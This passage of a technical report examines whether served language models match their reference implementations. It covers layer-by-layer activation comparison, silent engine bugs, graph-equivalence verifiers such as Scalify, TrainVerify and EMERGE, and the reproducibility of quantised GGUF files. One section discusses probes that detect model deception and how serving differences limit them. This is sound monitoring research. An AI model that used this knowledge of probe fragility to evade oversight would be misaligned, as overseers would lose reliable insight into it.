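The signal-to-noise ratio can miss errors in small values when a few values are very large, as they are in many language models. If a layer had one value of 1,000 and a thousand values of 1, a fault that set all the small values to zero would still leave a ratio of 30 decibels and a cosine similarity of 0.9995.

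The Inspector offers mean squared error, absolute error and signal-to-noise ratio, and engineers can add their own measures. NVIDIA's *Comparison Functions* lists the signal-to-noise ratio and a variant based on the peak value. It makes sense to use at least two measures, one that responds to scale and one to isolated errors.

A thread on the forum of AI chip maker Hailo shows how the choice of measure can confuse a diagnosis. In *Partial model comparison. hef vs onnx*, user804 reported a very large mismatch after the first layer of a text-recognition model that performed badly once converted. A respondent blamed the preparation of the inputs and recommended cosine similarity, which came out at 0.9999 for the first layers. But cosine similarity would also be close to 1 if one version had received inputs on the wrong scale, so the new score doesn't rule out the original suspicion. Further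 on, the similarity fell at layers 2, 10 and 16, which user804 identified as batch normalisation, an operation that rescales a layer's values. The suggested fix was to use more calibration images and 16-bit arithmetic around those layers, but the thread ends before anyone reports whether either worked.

### What the pattern across layers shows

The following numbers are invented. They are the relative error after each layer, which is the Euclidean norm of the difference between the two activation vectors divided by the norm of the reference vector.

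| Layer | Wrong preprocessing | Faulty operator in layer 4 | Accumulated rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.420 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.390 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.440 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.410 | 0.210 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 0.450 | 0.240 | 0.015 |
| 6 | 0.430 | 0.220 | 0.016 |

If the two versions prepare the input differently, the error is large from the first layer. An engineer who feeds both versions the same prepared numbers, as Rane did, won't see this pattern and has to test the preparation separately. A faulty operator causes a sudden jump in the error, which stays high because later layers receive bad inputs. If the jump occurs at layer 4, the engineer can confirm the cause by feeding that layer of the deployed version the reference's output from layer 3. If the error is still large, the fault is in layer 4.

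Rounding error usually grows slowly from layer to layer. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured it in three language models by changing only the batch size or the number format. It typically grew by about 1% per block of layers while the models read a prompt, and deeper blocks were about 1.6 times noisier than the third.

An error that grows slowly can still be harmful. Gu and colleagues studied 70 resolved reports of silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, and attributed about 19% to numerical precision alone, with no mistake in the logic. In one case, vLLM kept a running total in bfloat16 and the rounding errors built up.

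To separate faults from rounding, Gu and colleagues run the reference in both low and full precision. They then calculate

*R* = ‖*X*_T − *Y*_R‖ / (‖*X*_R − *Y*_R‖ + ε)

where *X*_T is the output of the engine under test, *X*_R is the reference's output in low precision, *Y*_R is its output in full precision, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The double bars mean the length of a list of numbers, as in the table. If the engine is only as inaccurate as low precision makes the reference, *R* is about 1. In correct components, the 99th percentile of *R* was at most 1.41, and in faulty ones *R* ranged from 3.13 to 1,094. Ekka flags the first component where *R* rises above 1.5 and stays there. It ignores brief spikes, which usually come from lining up the wrong values.

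A language model matches components and writes the code that lines up their outputs. On 17 real bugs, Ekka identified the faulty component in 80% of first attempts and in 88% of cases within five attempts, although each attempt could list three suspected components. It also diagnosed four errors that Gu and colleagues describe as new and that the engines' developers confirmed, but one of these is also among the 17 bugs. Each case cost about $30 on average.

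One of the 17 bugs shows why output checks alone may not be enough. Google's Gemma 3 model limits some layers to a "sliding window" of recent tokens, but vLLM applied that limit to every layer. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, fell by nearly 30%, with no error message. The model's output still looked plausible, and developers misdiagnosed the problem for months.

### Where differences start

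There is little evidence on which layers tend to diverge first. Li (2025) investigated this in 19 image models, comparing their final outputs, activations and task performance on a CPU with those on a GPU and with PyTorch's compiler. Li reports that early convolutional layers "can seed drift" in classifiers, and that the differences compound in the final part of object detectors.

That finding is best read as a hypothesis, since it is based on selective probing and Li gives no figures for individual layers. Li left a full survey of activations to future work because of the computation it would require.

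Tiny rounding errors don't explain most of the failed output checks either. Of 672 checks, 484 passed. The failures were spread almost evenly across the four tolerances, although Li writes that most occurred at the tightest, 0.000001. At that tolerance, 48 of 168 checks failed, compared with 48 at each of the next two and 44 at 0.001. Loosening the tolerance a thousandfold therefore eliminated only four failures. Some failures may have been crashes, since Li's published test program counts a crash as a failure.

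### What recording leaves out

An engineer can only compare values that the software computes separately and stores. Compilers often fuse several operations into one, so the intermediate results never reach memory. For this reason, ExecuTorch's Inspector treats each call to a delegate as a single operator. PyTorch's *delegate debugging* describes a map that the delegate's developers can supply to show which original operators a fused one contains. The map helps identify which operators might be at fault but can't recover the missing values. Ekka can likewise identify a faulty module but not the faulty line inside it.

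Recordings also cover only the test inputs. Gu and colleagues say their method is less suitable for concurrency bugs, which may appear only when many people use the engine at once. A sampler fault like the one in llama.cpp can leave the activations for a given text unchanged.

Recording activations can change the program. In PyTorch's compiler, a hook on certain modules forces them to run outside the compiled code, so the engineer measures a different program from the one users run. By default the compiler also doesn't check whether hooks have changed, so it may ignore a hook added after compilation. In *Timing model modules*, a PyTorch user reports that hooks made the compiler repeatedly try to recompile the model, until the compiled version was slower than the uncompiled one. One of the 2025 faults in Anthropic's Claude, which a later section covers, changed depending on whether debugging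 tools were on.

*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) reports that saving activations slowed text generation substantially and filled most of about 3 TB of storage. A company could spare the time and storage to do this for a few test prompts but not for all its traffic.

### Research on model internals

Some researchers also use a model's activations to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts, for example, whether the model is being deceptive. Probes are usually used to study the training gap, but whether their findings apply to the model people use depends on the deployment gap. A finding from a reference implementation carries over only to the extent that the served version's activations match those of the reference.

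Khatri trained 768 probes on activations from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B to classify film reviews as positive or not, or text messages as spam or not. To test how much disagreement the probes could tolerate, Khatri then changed the batch size and number format and counted how many individual classifications changed.

In bfloat16, changing the batch size typically moved activations by around 1%, which was rarely enough to affect a probe. When the probes read the end of the prompt, only 0.076% of verdicts changed. The models' outputs changed more often, with a different first generated token for 2.1% of inputs. By the twentieth token, the two runs had different tokens for 25% of inputs.

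At the twentieth token, 2.8% of probe verdicts changed. The rate was 12.9% where the two runs had produced different text, and 0.15% where the tokens Khatri checked were the same. So the verdicts changed mainly because the text differed, not because the probes became less reliable. Accuracy moved by only 0.31 points, which hid most of the changed verdicts, as it did most of the flips in Rane's 8-bit builds. In single precision, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

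The tasks were easy, with batches of at most 16 and no quantised weights. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive. One configuration failed completely because Gemma-3-4B's activations exceeded the largest number that float16 can hold, and 80% of the stored results were not valid numbers.

Quantisation changes activations more than batch size does. *DECK* (2026) compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 4-bit and 16-bit form on identical text and found an average cosine similarity of 0.98 in the last layer. If the two sets of activations are equally long, they differ by 20% of that length, far more than the 1% in Khatri's batch-size tests, though the paper calls the change slight. Probes trained separately on the 4-bit and 16-bit activations gave the same result, which supports the paper's finding in both versions but doesn't show that a probe trained on one would work on the other. *VeriLLM*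 (2025) found that simple statistical tests could distinguish the activations of a quantised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from those of the full-precision model, even across different hardware.

It's hard to check served models directly because engines often don't expose their activations. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), a thesis, uses a common workaround, which is to generate text in vLLM, then feed it through the same model in Transformers and record the activations there. This avoids the main problem Khatri found, since both runs contain the same text. The thesis still reports small but significant differences between the two programs' token probabilities.

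Replaying text through the same engine may not reproduce the activations exactly either. *Vosti* (2026) reports that one of SGLang's attention routines uses different numerical methods for reading a prompt and for generating new tokens. A replay treats the generated text as a prompt, so it uses the prompt-reading method for tokens that were originally produced with the generation method. According to the paper, such differences aren't necessarily bugs.

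The workaround has a bigger problem when the engine has a bug. If researchers had used Transformers to replay text from the faulty Gemma 3 deployment, they would have recorded activations from a reference model with correct sliding windows, so the recording wouldn't show how the served model produced the text.

Newer tools record activations inside the engine instead. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) presents a plug-in that reads and changes activations in vLLM. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) records them during ordinary generation on several GPUs, which earlier interpretability methods mostly couldn't do. With these tools, researchers could run the same prompts in both the reference and the served engine and count how many of a probe's classifications change. Outside researchers can do this for models whose weights are public, but only the provider can do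 it for a closed model.

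## Comparing computation graphs at Amazon and in vLLM

Comparing activations requires judging how much difference rounding can explain, and it covers only the inputs that an engineer runs. Comparing the two computation graphs can avoid both problems. If an engineer can show algebraically that the graphs describe the same calculation, they agree on every input they accept, and nobody has to measure a noise floor. Researchers have built tools that do this for models split across many chips and for models that two teams implemented separately.

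### Capturing a graph from running code

Most developers write their models as Python programs, so a tool first has to extract a graph from the code. PyTorch does this with TorchDynamo, the front end of its compiler. According to PyTorch's *Dynamo Core Concepts* (2025), TorchDynamo steps through the program's bytecode, the simple instructions Python makes from source code, and lists the PyTorch operations in order. This produces a graph, leftover Python code that doesn't fit in the graph, and "guards". Guards are the conditions under which the graph is valid, such as the input's shape and number format.

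When TorchDynamo reaches code it can't trace, it ends the graph, lets Python run that code, and starts a new graph afterwards. In PyTorch's example, a function squares a number and halves it, saves the result to disk, then cubes the result and divides by six. TorchDynamo makes one graph for the arithmetic before the save and another for the arithmetic after it, and neither graph contains the save. Data-dependent `if` statements and calls to C functions can cause such breaks.

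A captured graph also depends on the input used to capture it. By default, it is valid only for inputs of the same shape, and TorchDynamo traces the program again if the shape changes. If a model treats prompts of more than 4,096 tokens differently, a graph captured with a short prompt contains only the short-prompt calculation, so verifying that graph doesn't check how the model handles long prompts.

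Engineers can also take the graph from a compiler. Compilers translate a program in several steps, and the forms between the source code and the chip's instructions are called intermediate representations. A graph taken from one of these includes any changes the framework has already made, such as dividing the work among chips, but not the compiler's later changes.

### E-graphs and equality saturation

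Two graphs can calculate the same thing with different operations, so matching them node by node doesn't work. An e-graph solves this by storing many versions of an expression at once. *Equality Saturation Theory Exploration à la Carte* (Pal, Saiki and colleagues, 2023) describes an e-graph as a collection of e-classes, each a set of equivalent e-nodes. An e-node is an operation whose inputs are e-classes, so it stands for the operation applied to any member of those classes.

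Hartmann, He and Yoneki (2024), in *Optimizing Tensor Computation Graphs with Equality Saturation and Monte Carlo Tree Search*, use the expression (a × 2) / 2 as an example. It starts as four e-classes, containing a, 2, a × 2 and (a × 2) / 2. Three rules are enough to show that the whole expression equals a:

1. (x × y) / z = x × (y / z). This adds a × (2 / 2) to the e-class of (a × 2) / 2, and creates a new e-class for 2 / 2.
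2. x / x = 1, if x isn't zero. This puts 1 in the same e-class as 2 / 2, so a × (2 / 2) now also stands for a × 1.
3. x × 1 = x. This merges the e-class of a × 1, which is also that of (a × 2) / 2, with the e-class of a.

Rules add to the e-graph but never delete from it. An ordinary compiler might replace a × 2 with a faster operation and lose the form that the first rule needs. Equality saturation, which Tate and colleagues proposed in 2009, keeps every form and applies all the rules until they produce nothing new. On a large graph this can take too much time or memory, so tools have to limit the search.

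When two e-classes are found to be equal and merge, applying the same operation to each must give equal results, so those results merge too. Because of this property, called congruence, one merge near the input can cause many others later in the graph.

To compare two models, a tool puts both graphs into one e-graph, records how their inputs and weights correspond, and applies the rules. If the two outputs end up in the same e-class, the graphs are equivalent.

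In the small example, the method would miss that the expressions are equal if it lacked the rule x / x = 1, because they would stay in separate e-classes. The rules also describe exact arithmetic, so the method can treat two expressions as equal even when a computer gets different results for them. The largest single-precision number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so if a is 3 × 10³⁸, doubling it overflows to infinity, and halving infinity still gives infinity.

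### The attention-layout bug

*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to two Amazon frameworks, Transformers NeuronX and NeuronX Distributed. Both run models on Amazon's AI chips, and three of the paper's six authors work at Amazon. Their tool, Scalify, compares the graph of a model split across many devices with a reference graph of the same model on a single device.

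The paper's main example is a bug in how Transformers NeuronX arranged the output of an attention layer. Suppose the model is reading two prompts, A and B, with three tokens each. The attention result is a table with one row per token, in this order:

A1, B1, A2, B2, A3, B3

The next step needs the rows grouped by prompt. The faulty code cut the table into two groups of three, which gave (A1, B1, A2) and (B2, A3, B3). The repaired code cuts it into three groups of two, one for each token position, and then swaps the two axes, which gives (A1, A2, A3) and (B1, B2, B3).

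The faulty version mixed the two prompts together, but it produced a block of the same shape as the correct version, so the software raised no error. The two versions give identical results when the batch contains only one prompt, so a developer who tested prompts one at a time would have missed the bug. Finding the bug took significant time, though the fix was simple.

Scalify distinguishes such layouts by giving each axis a symbol and tracking the symbols through every rearrangement. A merged axis has a different symbolic form depending on whether position or prompt changes slowest, even if it has six rows either way. When Zulkifli and colleagues reproduced the bug, Scalify found an addition whose two inputs matched the reference through different rearrangements. The addition would have combined the wrong numbers, so no rule could merge it with its counterpart in the reference.

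After one mismatch, everything downstream usually fails to match too. Scalify therefore reports only the operations that failed to match even though their inputs matched, along with the file and line number. In this case it reported the addition, whose inputs led back to a variable that the code had reshaped incorrectly.

### Bugs in splitting the work

Many of the other bugs involve adding up results from several chips. Suppose a layer calculates 1×5 + 2×6 + 3×7 + 4×8, which is 70. One chip calculates the first two products and gets 17, and another calculates the last two and gets 53. An operation called an all-reduce then adds the partial sums and gives both chips the answer, 70. The program runs normally even if the developer makes a mistake with the all-reduce. If the developer forgets it, the chips continue with 17 and 53. If the developer includes it twice, both chips get 140.

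Scalify labels 17 and 53 as partial results, and only an operation that combines them properly can turn them into a match for the reference. Zulkifli and colleagues tested this and similar rules on 19 real bugs, most of them from other software such as DeepSpeed and Megatron-LM:

| Fault | Bugs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong attention layout | 1 | Located the function or data structure |
| Wrong layout when chips exchange data | 1 | Located the instruction |
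| Missing all-reduce | 4 | Located the function |
| Missing normalisation | 2 | Located the function |
| Unnecessary all-reduce | 4 | Located the instruction |
| Wrong group of chips | 4 | Located the instruction |
| Inconsistent number format | 1 | Located the instruction |
| Wrong slicing of stored attention data | 1 | Missed |
| Wrong layout of the logits | 1 | Missed |

Scalify detected 17 of the 19 bugs, each in under a minute. It missed the other two because they occurred outside the stage where the framework compiles the graph. The researchers had rewritten all the bugs for Transformers NeuronX, so the test shows that Scalify recognises these types of bug, but not that it would have caught them in the original software.

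Scalify also found five previously unknown bugs. Three were in Transformers NeuronX and involved the layout or division of data. The other two, in NeuronX Distributed, involved the order of operations and precision changes. For one of them, Scalify flagged the function that calculates position encodings, but the inconsistency came from the compiler. Zulkifli and colleagues describe all five as causing severe errors and reported them to the developers.

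Scalify verified correct models quickly, taking 48 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B and 2 minutes 37 seconds for Llama-3.1-405B on a six-core laptop processor with 16 GB of memory. The larger model has about 50 times as many weights but only about four times as many layers. Scalify checks the structure of the graph rather than the values of the weights, so bigger matrices don't slow it down. It also checks one layer at a time and reuses the result for layers with the same structure. When it didn't divide the graph into layers, it ran out of resources even on the 8B model.

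The two bugs that Scalify missed were software bugs, so the paper goes too far when it claims that developers can rule out software bugs in a model Scalify has verified and look for numerical errors or faulty hardware instead. Scalify's guarantee also depends on its rules, which the researchers wrote by hand in about 6,500 lines of code. A wrong rule could merge two calculations that differ.

### Checking a training plan with a solver

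Faults in splitting up the work can also occur during training, where they affect the weights themselves and so belong to the training gap. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) checks for them with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of equations and conditions has a solution. It replaces the numbers in both graphs with symbols, derives a formula for each output, and uses the solver to check whether any input would make the outputs differ. If none would, the graphs are equivalent in exact arithmetic; otherwise, the solver can provide such an input as a counterexample.

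A large model has too many numbers for this to work directly, so TrainVerify cuts both graphs into matching stages and checks each one separately. It also shrinks the matrices, which is possible because every entry in a matrix product comes from the same formula applied to different numbers. The rows and columns being multiplied must keep at least two entries, because otherwise there would be no addition to check. Lu and colleagues prove that a result for the small version also holds for the full-sized one.

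TrainVerify reports verifying training plans for Llama 3 405B and DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and says that verification took up to half a day for the largest models. Zulkifli and colleagues, citing an earlier preprint of the paper, say that it takes days on Llama 3 405B. Scalify's time of under three minutes isn't directly comparable with either figure, because Scalify checked only the forward calculation, which produces the model's output, while TrainVerify checked a whole training step, including the gradients and the changes to the weights. PyTorch's tracing normally records only the forward calculation, so TrainVerify had to reconstruct the rest.

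TrainVerify also needs a record of how each block of data in the original graph was divided. The training framework that Lu and colleagues used discarded this information, so they changed the framework to keep it. Scalify needs similar information about the model's inputs, which it gets by adding logging to the compiler.

Some differences between the graphs are deliberate. In DeepSeek-V3, for example, each token uses only a few of the model's subnetworks, and training systems often limit the choice to subnetworks on certain machines to reduce traffic between them. Users can have TrainVerify replace such a shortcut with the exact calculation before comparing the graphs, but the verdict then doesn't cover the shortcut's effect.

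### GPT-2 in Transformers and vLLM

Scalify and TrainVerify each compare two graphs from the same framework. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares models in Hugging Face's Transformers with separate implementations of the same models in vLLM. Its tool, EMERGE, runs both implementations on the same inputs, looks for matching values, and infers rules that could explain the matches, because writing rules by hand for every difference would be impractical.

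One example comes from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. For the same step, Transformers uses an operation called `addmm` and vLLM uses one called `linear`:

addmm(b, a, c) = b + a·c

linear(a, w, b) = a·wᵀ + b

Here a is the layer's input, b is a list of numbers to add, and c and w are weight matrices. The ᵀ means the matrix is transposed, so its rows become columns. The two operations give the same result if w is the transpose of c.

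If a = (1, 2), b = (10, 20) and the matrix c has rows (3, 4) and (5, 6), then a·c is (13, 16), and `addmm` adds b to get (23, 36). vLLM stores the transpose of c, with rows (3, 5) and (4, 6), and `linear` transposes it back and also gets (23, 36). If vLLM had stored c unchanged, `linear` would have returned (21, 37) without an error, because transposing a square matrix doesn't change its shape.

EMERGE first compares the weights that the two programs loaded and finds that one matrix is the transpose of the other. It then merges the earlier steps, which both programs carry out in the same way. At this point the outputs of `addmm` and `linear` have matching values but are still in different e-classes. EMERGE traces both back to the inputs they share and proposes a general rule:

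linear(a, transpose(c), b) = addmm(b, a, c)

The rule follows directly from the definitions above, but EMERGE's solver doesn't handle `linear`, so EMERGE only tests the rule on random inputs. It then merges the two outputs and reuses the rule in later layers.

EMERGE can prove simpler rules about rearranging data. For example, Transformers splits one block of numbers into pieces of 512, while vLLM divides it into three equal parts. The results are the same if the block is 1,536 numbers wide, and the solver proves the rule under that condition. With 1,537 numbers, Transformers would produce four pieces and vLLM would produce three.

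Attention is harder to compare because the Transformers library uses several separate operations, while vLLM combines them in a single kernel whose inner workings don't appear in the graph. EMERGE again relies on random tests.

Rounding differences could still build up across layers and hide real matches. To limit this, EMERGE keeps only one value for each merged e-class and uses it to recalculate the next operations in both graphs. Engineers do something similar when they run a suspect layer on the reference's activations.

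### What EMERGE found and missed

Zhan and colleagues tested EMERGE on 13 known bugs from Transformers and vLLM, and it detected 10. It identified the exact operation in six cases, the right part of the model in three, and a point further downstream in one. TTrace, an earlier tool that compares intermediate values, detected seven of the 13 and never identified the exact operation.

Two of the three bugs that EMERGE missed were in code that its test inputs never triggered. One affected Mistral's sliding window on long prompts, and the other affected a form of position encoding that Phi-3.5 uses for long contexts. A graph captured on short inputs is likely to miss bugs like these. The third bug involved how vLLM loaded weights from a GGUF file, which happens outside the captured graph.

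EMERGE also found eight new issues. The developers confirmed all of them and had fixed two by the time of the paper, and changes for the others were under review. In three of the eight, some of the faster attention routines ignored the same setting, which turns a scaling step on or off. One of those three was in Transformers, which the other comparisons treat as the reference, so a mismatch doesn't show which program is wrong.

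Some of these faults appear only with unusual settings. The fault in vLLM's version of the first Qwen model is more serious. vLLM had left out a calculation that the model needs for long inputs, so the fault appears even with the default settings whenever the input is longer than the model's basic context window.

EMERGE also reported that the two implementations were equivalent for correct versions of five model families. The checks took from 11 seconds for GPT-2 to 350 seconds for a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. Zhan and colleagues haven't tried EMERGE on models with 200 billion parameters or more.

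The five verdicts used 86 rules, counting a rule once for each model that needed it. The solver proved 64 of them, and the other 22 only passed random tests. Zhan and colleagues say that the results confirm "full functional equivalence", but a verdict that depends on a rule that was only tested isn't a proof. This probably applies to all five models, because the solver can't check vLLM's attention kernel. The researchers saw no case in which a tested rule led to a wrong verdict, but they acknowledge that it could happen.

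EMERGE's weight matching is another weakness. Its default tolerance is 0.01, and it accepts a match between two weight matrices without support from a further rule. With an absolute tolerance of that size, a weight of 0.020 would match one of 0.015. Comparing the weights directly is a better way to check whether both programs loaded the same numbers.

### What each verdict means

| Tool | If the graphs match | If they don't match |
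|---|---|---|
| Scalify | The split model calculates the same function as the single-device model in exact arithmetic, provided the rules and the record of how the inputs were divided are correct | The split model is wrong, or the rules can't connect two correct graphs |
| TrainVerify | The training plan gives the same results as the original model in exact arithmetic, except for any shortcuts the user told it to replace | The solver found a counterexample, or couldn't settle the question |
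| EMERGE | The graphs captured from the test inputs match, according to rules that it proved or tested | The implementations differ, or the search ended before finding the rules it needed |

Scalify is more likely to reject a correct graph if the developers have used an unfamiliar optimisation. It compares one layer at a time, so it may reject a valid change that moves work between layers. It also handles only rearrangements that swap, merge or split whole axes. An engineer who gets a failed match can run both graphs on the same inputs to see whether the results differ. A counterexample from TrainVerify is stronger evidence than a failed match, because it is a specific case in which the results differ.

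Random tests have the opposite problem, because they can accept a faulty kernel. They would miss a fault like the wrong memory offset that Shi described in vLLM unless they happened to create the arrangement of data that triggers it.

### Faults that a matching graph can't rule out

Two equivalent graphs can still give different answers because of rounding. Scalify's rules treat a sum split among 32 processor cores as equal to the same sum on one device, which is true only in exact arithmetic. Scalify can detect that two graphs use different number formats, but it doesn't calculate how much rounding error either format causes.

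The graph shows which operation should run, but not whether the software and the chip carry it out correctly. If a node represents matrix multiplication, Scalify and TrainVerify assume that the kernel multiplies matrices. They would miss a kernel that reads the wrong memory or a chip that occasionally makes arithmetic mistakes. EMERGE runs the kernels, so it may detect such a fault, but only if it occurs during the test.

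Other faults occur before or after the calculation that the graph describes. The sampler can pick tokens incorrectly from correct logits, as llama.cpp's did. The temperature may be wrong, or the prompt template may give the model text its developers didn't intend. A weight file may also be damaged, which Scalify and TrainVerify can't detect because they don't use the weights' values. Two equivalent graphs can also both be wrong, and proving that a network's outputs have a particular property takes other methods, which a later section covers.

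Comparing numbers can fill some of these gaps. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes checks that Amazon runs on its training jobs, including checks on loading, exporting and serving the model. Before loading a checkpoint, Plumbline fills every weight with NaN ("not a number"), so any weight the loader skips is easy to spot. To test the export, it runs one training step with a learning rate of zero, which should leave the weights unchanged, then checks that the exported weights match the original checkpoint bit for bit.

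Rounding affects the gradients, so Plumbline can't require them to match exactly. It measures how much they vary between two identical runs, and how much they change when the reference uses bfloat16 instead of single precision. It reports a fault in a group of layers only if the error is more than four times the larger of these two amounts. In tests of five models on three training frameworks, Plumbline found 61 problems, 32 of which produced no error message.

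To check serving, Plumbline runs the exported model and the original checkpoint on the same inference engine and compares their behaviour. This can reveal a fault in the export. But a fault in the engine, such as the sliding-window bug that affected Gemma 3 in vLLM, would affect both versions, so the comparison might not reveal it.

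## Rebuilding quantised model files from Hugging Face

Amazon can compare an exported model with its checkpoint because it has both. Someone who downloads a model to run at home usually has only the converted file, often made by a stranger. Developers release the full-precision weights, typically on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Other people then compress the weights to a few bits each and upload the results as GGUF files, which llama.cpp can run on a laptop.

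A developer's signature on the original weights doesn't cover a quantised copy, because quantising changes the file's hash. In the signing format from OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, the developer signs a list of the hashes of every file in a release, including the weights and the tokenizer. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* adds a public log of signatures, so that a rogue employee can't quietly release a model in the company's name. The person who quantised the model can sign the new file, but someone who had tampered with the weights could do the same.

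To check that a GGUF file came from the signed weights, someone has to compress those weights again and compare the result with the file. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examines how often an outsider can do this.

### What determines the file

Liu and Tsai write the compressed file *Q* as

*Q* = *T*(*W*, *θ*, *C*, *M*; *E*)

where *T* is the quantisation program and the other letters are its inputs:

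- *W*: the source weights
- *θ*: the recipe, which sets the number format of each tensor (a block of weights, such as one matrix)
- *C*: the calibration data
- *M*: the tokenizer, prompt template and other metadata
- *E*: the build environment, meaning the llama.cpp release, the compiler and its settings, and the type of processor

A file's label doesn't fully specify how the file was quantised. A label such as Q4_K_M stands for a mixture of formats, mostly 4-bit, and the mixture can change between releases of llama.cpp. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested files from the library of Ollama, a popular program built on llama.cpp. One, a version of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini labelled q2_K, stores 32 of its attention tensors in a 2-bit format. The current llama.cpp uses a 3-bit format for those tensors under the same label. The library's file solved none of 164 programming problems, while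 a rebuild with the current mixture solved 21.

The calibration data is usually an "importance matrix". To build it, llama.cpp runs the model on sample text and collects statistics about the model's activations. It then uses these statistics to determine which rounding errors matter most.

The prompt template affects a model's performance even though it isn't part of the weights. Patodiya found that two files of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a programming model, had no template, so Ollama used a generic one. The files solved 16 and 18 of the 164 problems this way, but they solved 98 and 101 with the template the model was trained to use.

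### How a compiler setting changes the weights

llama.cpp's most common formats handle weights in groups of 256, divided into smaller blocks. They store integer codes, as 8-bit quantisation does, with a separate scale for each block. Ignoring the offset that some formats also use, llama.cpp searches for the scale *s* that minimises

Σ *h*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *s* × *q*ᵢ)²

where *x*ᵢ is a weight, *q*ᵢ is its code and *h*ᵢ is its importance.

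When two candidate scales have almost equal errors, a tiny rounding difference determines which one llama.cpp picks. For a weight of 0.249, the nearest code is 2 with a scale of 0.1, which gives 0.2, but 3 with a scale of 0.099, which gives 0.297.

A compiler setting called floating-point contraction affects the rounding. To calculate *a* × *b* + *c*, a processor can round the product before adding *c*, or fuse the two steps and round only at the end. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gives 0.01 if the processor first rounds 5.6088 to 5.61, and 0.0088 if it doesn't.

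Liu and Tsai compressed the same 1.5-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on an Apple computer and a Linux PC, using the same llama.cpp release. Repeating the compression on one machine always produced the same file. The two machines produced different files for three of the four formats tested, and matching files only for Q8_0, an 8-bit format that doesn't need a scale search. All four formats matched when Liu and Tsai turned off floating-point contraction with the compiler option `-ffp-contract=off`. A llama.cpp contributor had already reported the cause and the fix, and Liu and Tsai confirmed both.

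Switching contraction on or off changed only 0.22% of the weights in the Q4_K_M file, typically by 1.4% of their tensor's standard deviation. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 10.750 with contraction off and 10.744 with it on. That difference of 0.06% is too small to distinguish from chance. Liu and Tsai measured this for one model, one format and one collection of text, and they didn't count flips, which can occur even when average perplexity barely changes.

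A compiler update can change the setting without anyone choosing to. Apple's version of the clang compiler began contracting by default in version 14, according to *Resolve #883*, a software change from the mobile-phone standards body 3GPP. The new default changed the output of 3GPP's code, and its developers fixed the problem with the same compiler option.

### The 200 most popular repositories

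In August 2026, Liu and Tsai listed the 200 GGUF repositories with the most downloads on Hugging Face over the previous 30 days. Two had no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. Liu and Tsai chose one file from each repository, preferably a Q4_K_M, and read its header, where GGUF stores the metadata.

None of the 198 repositories passed the check, which required that an outsider could obtain the source weights and any importance matrix, and could find a record of the llama.cpp version and the build environment.

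The test partly guaranteed this result. GGML's *GGUF*, the format's specification, says that a file contains all the information needed to load a model. That doesn't include how the file was built, and the format has no standard field for the compiler or processor. No repository could have passed on metadata alone, so Liu and Tsai also searched the model cards, the descriptions that publishers write. Nineteen cards named the llama.cpp release, and 18 of those came from two publishers who use a standard template. None named the compiler, the processor type or the contraction setting.

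The other inputs, the source weights and any importance matrix, were easier to find and were available for 148 of the repositories. This is an upper estimate because it counts the parent model's weights for models that someone had trained further. The number falls to 111 if the repository itself has to include a full-precision GGUF file.

The zero is therefore a finding about the records that publishers keep. An outsider might still rebuild a file by trying likely environments until one produced a match. For 44 of the files, Liu and Tsai haven't shown that the environment affects the output at all.

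### Rebuilding eight files

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild two files from each of four repositories in the sample. All four belong to the uploader bartowski, who discloses more than most. Each repository includes a full-precision GGUF file and an importance matrix, and its card names the llama.cpp release.

They first used only what the card disclosed, with llama.cpp's standard recipe for each label. They then copied the recipe from the header of the published file and turned contraction off. The table shows how many tensors matched exactly:

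| Model | File | Card alone, PC | Recipe copied and contraction off, PC | Recipe copied and contraction off, Apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Q4_K_M | 260 of 335 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Q4_K_M | 260 of 335 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Q4_K_M | 341 of 441 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q4_K_M | 170 of 339 | 141 | 141 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Q8_0 | 299 of 335 | 335 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Q8_0 | 299 of 335 | 335 | 334 |
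| Qwen3.5-4B | Q8_0 | 393 of 441 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q8_0 | 339 of 339 | 339 | 339 |

None of the Q4_K_M files matched when rebuilt from the model card alone. With the two missing details added, seven of the eight files matched on the x86 PC and five matched on the arm64 Apple computer.

The recipe was the main obstacle on the PC. Bartowski's files for the Qwen3.5 models keep some tensors at 32 bits and store others with more bits than the standard Q4_K_M recipe does. The contraction setting mattered only on the Apple computer, because the llama.cpp release used for those models leaves contraction off by default on PCs.

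The two 8-bit files that failed on the Apple computer each differed in one tensor, which contained blocks of zeros. The two processors store different codes for these blocks, but the codes represent the same values. The files would therefore behave identically, but a hash check would reject them.

Liu and Tsai could not reproduce the Q4_K_M file of Qwen2.5-7B with any of the six combinations of processor, compiler and contraction setting they tried. The file comes from an older llama.cpp release that adapts the program to the processor that compiles it, so the output also depends on which instructions that processor supports.

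They had more success with other recent files. Once they copied the recipes, they reproduced all 23 compressed versions of Qwen3.5-0.8B and two versions of a model from IBM's Granite family. But these files also came from bartowski, so the trial gives little idea of how often rebuilding would work on files from publishers who disclose less.

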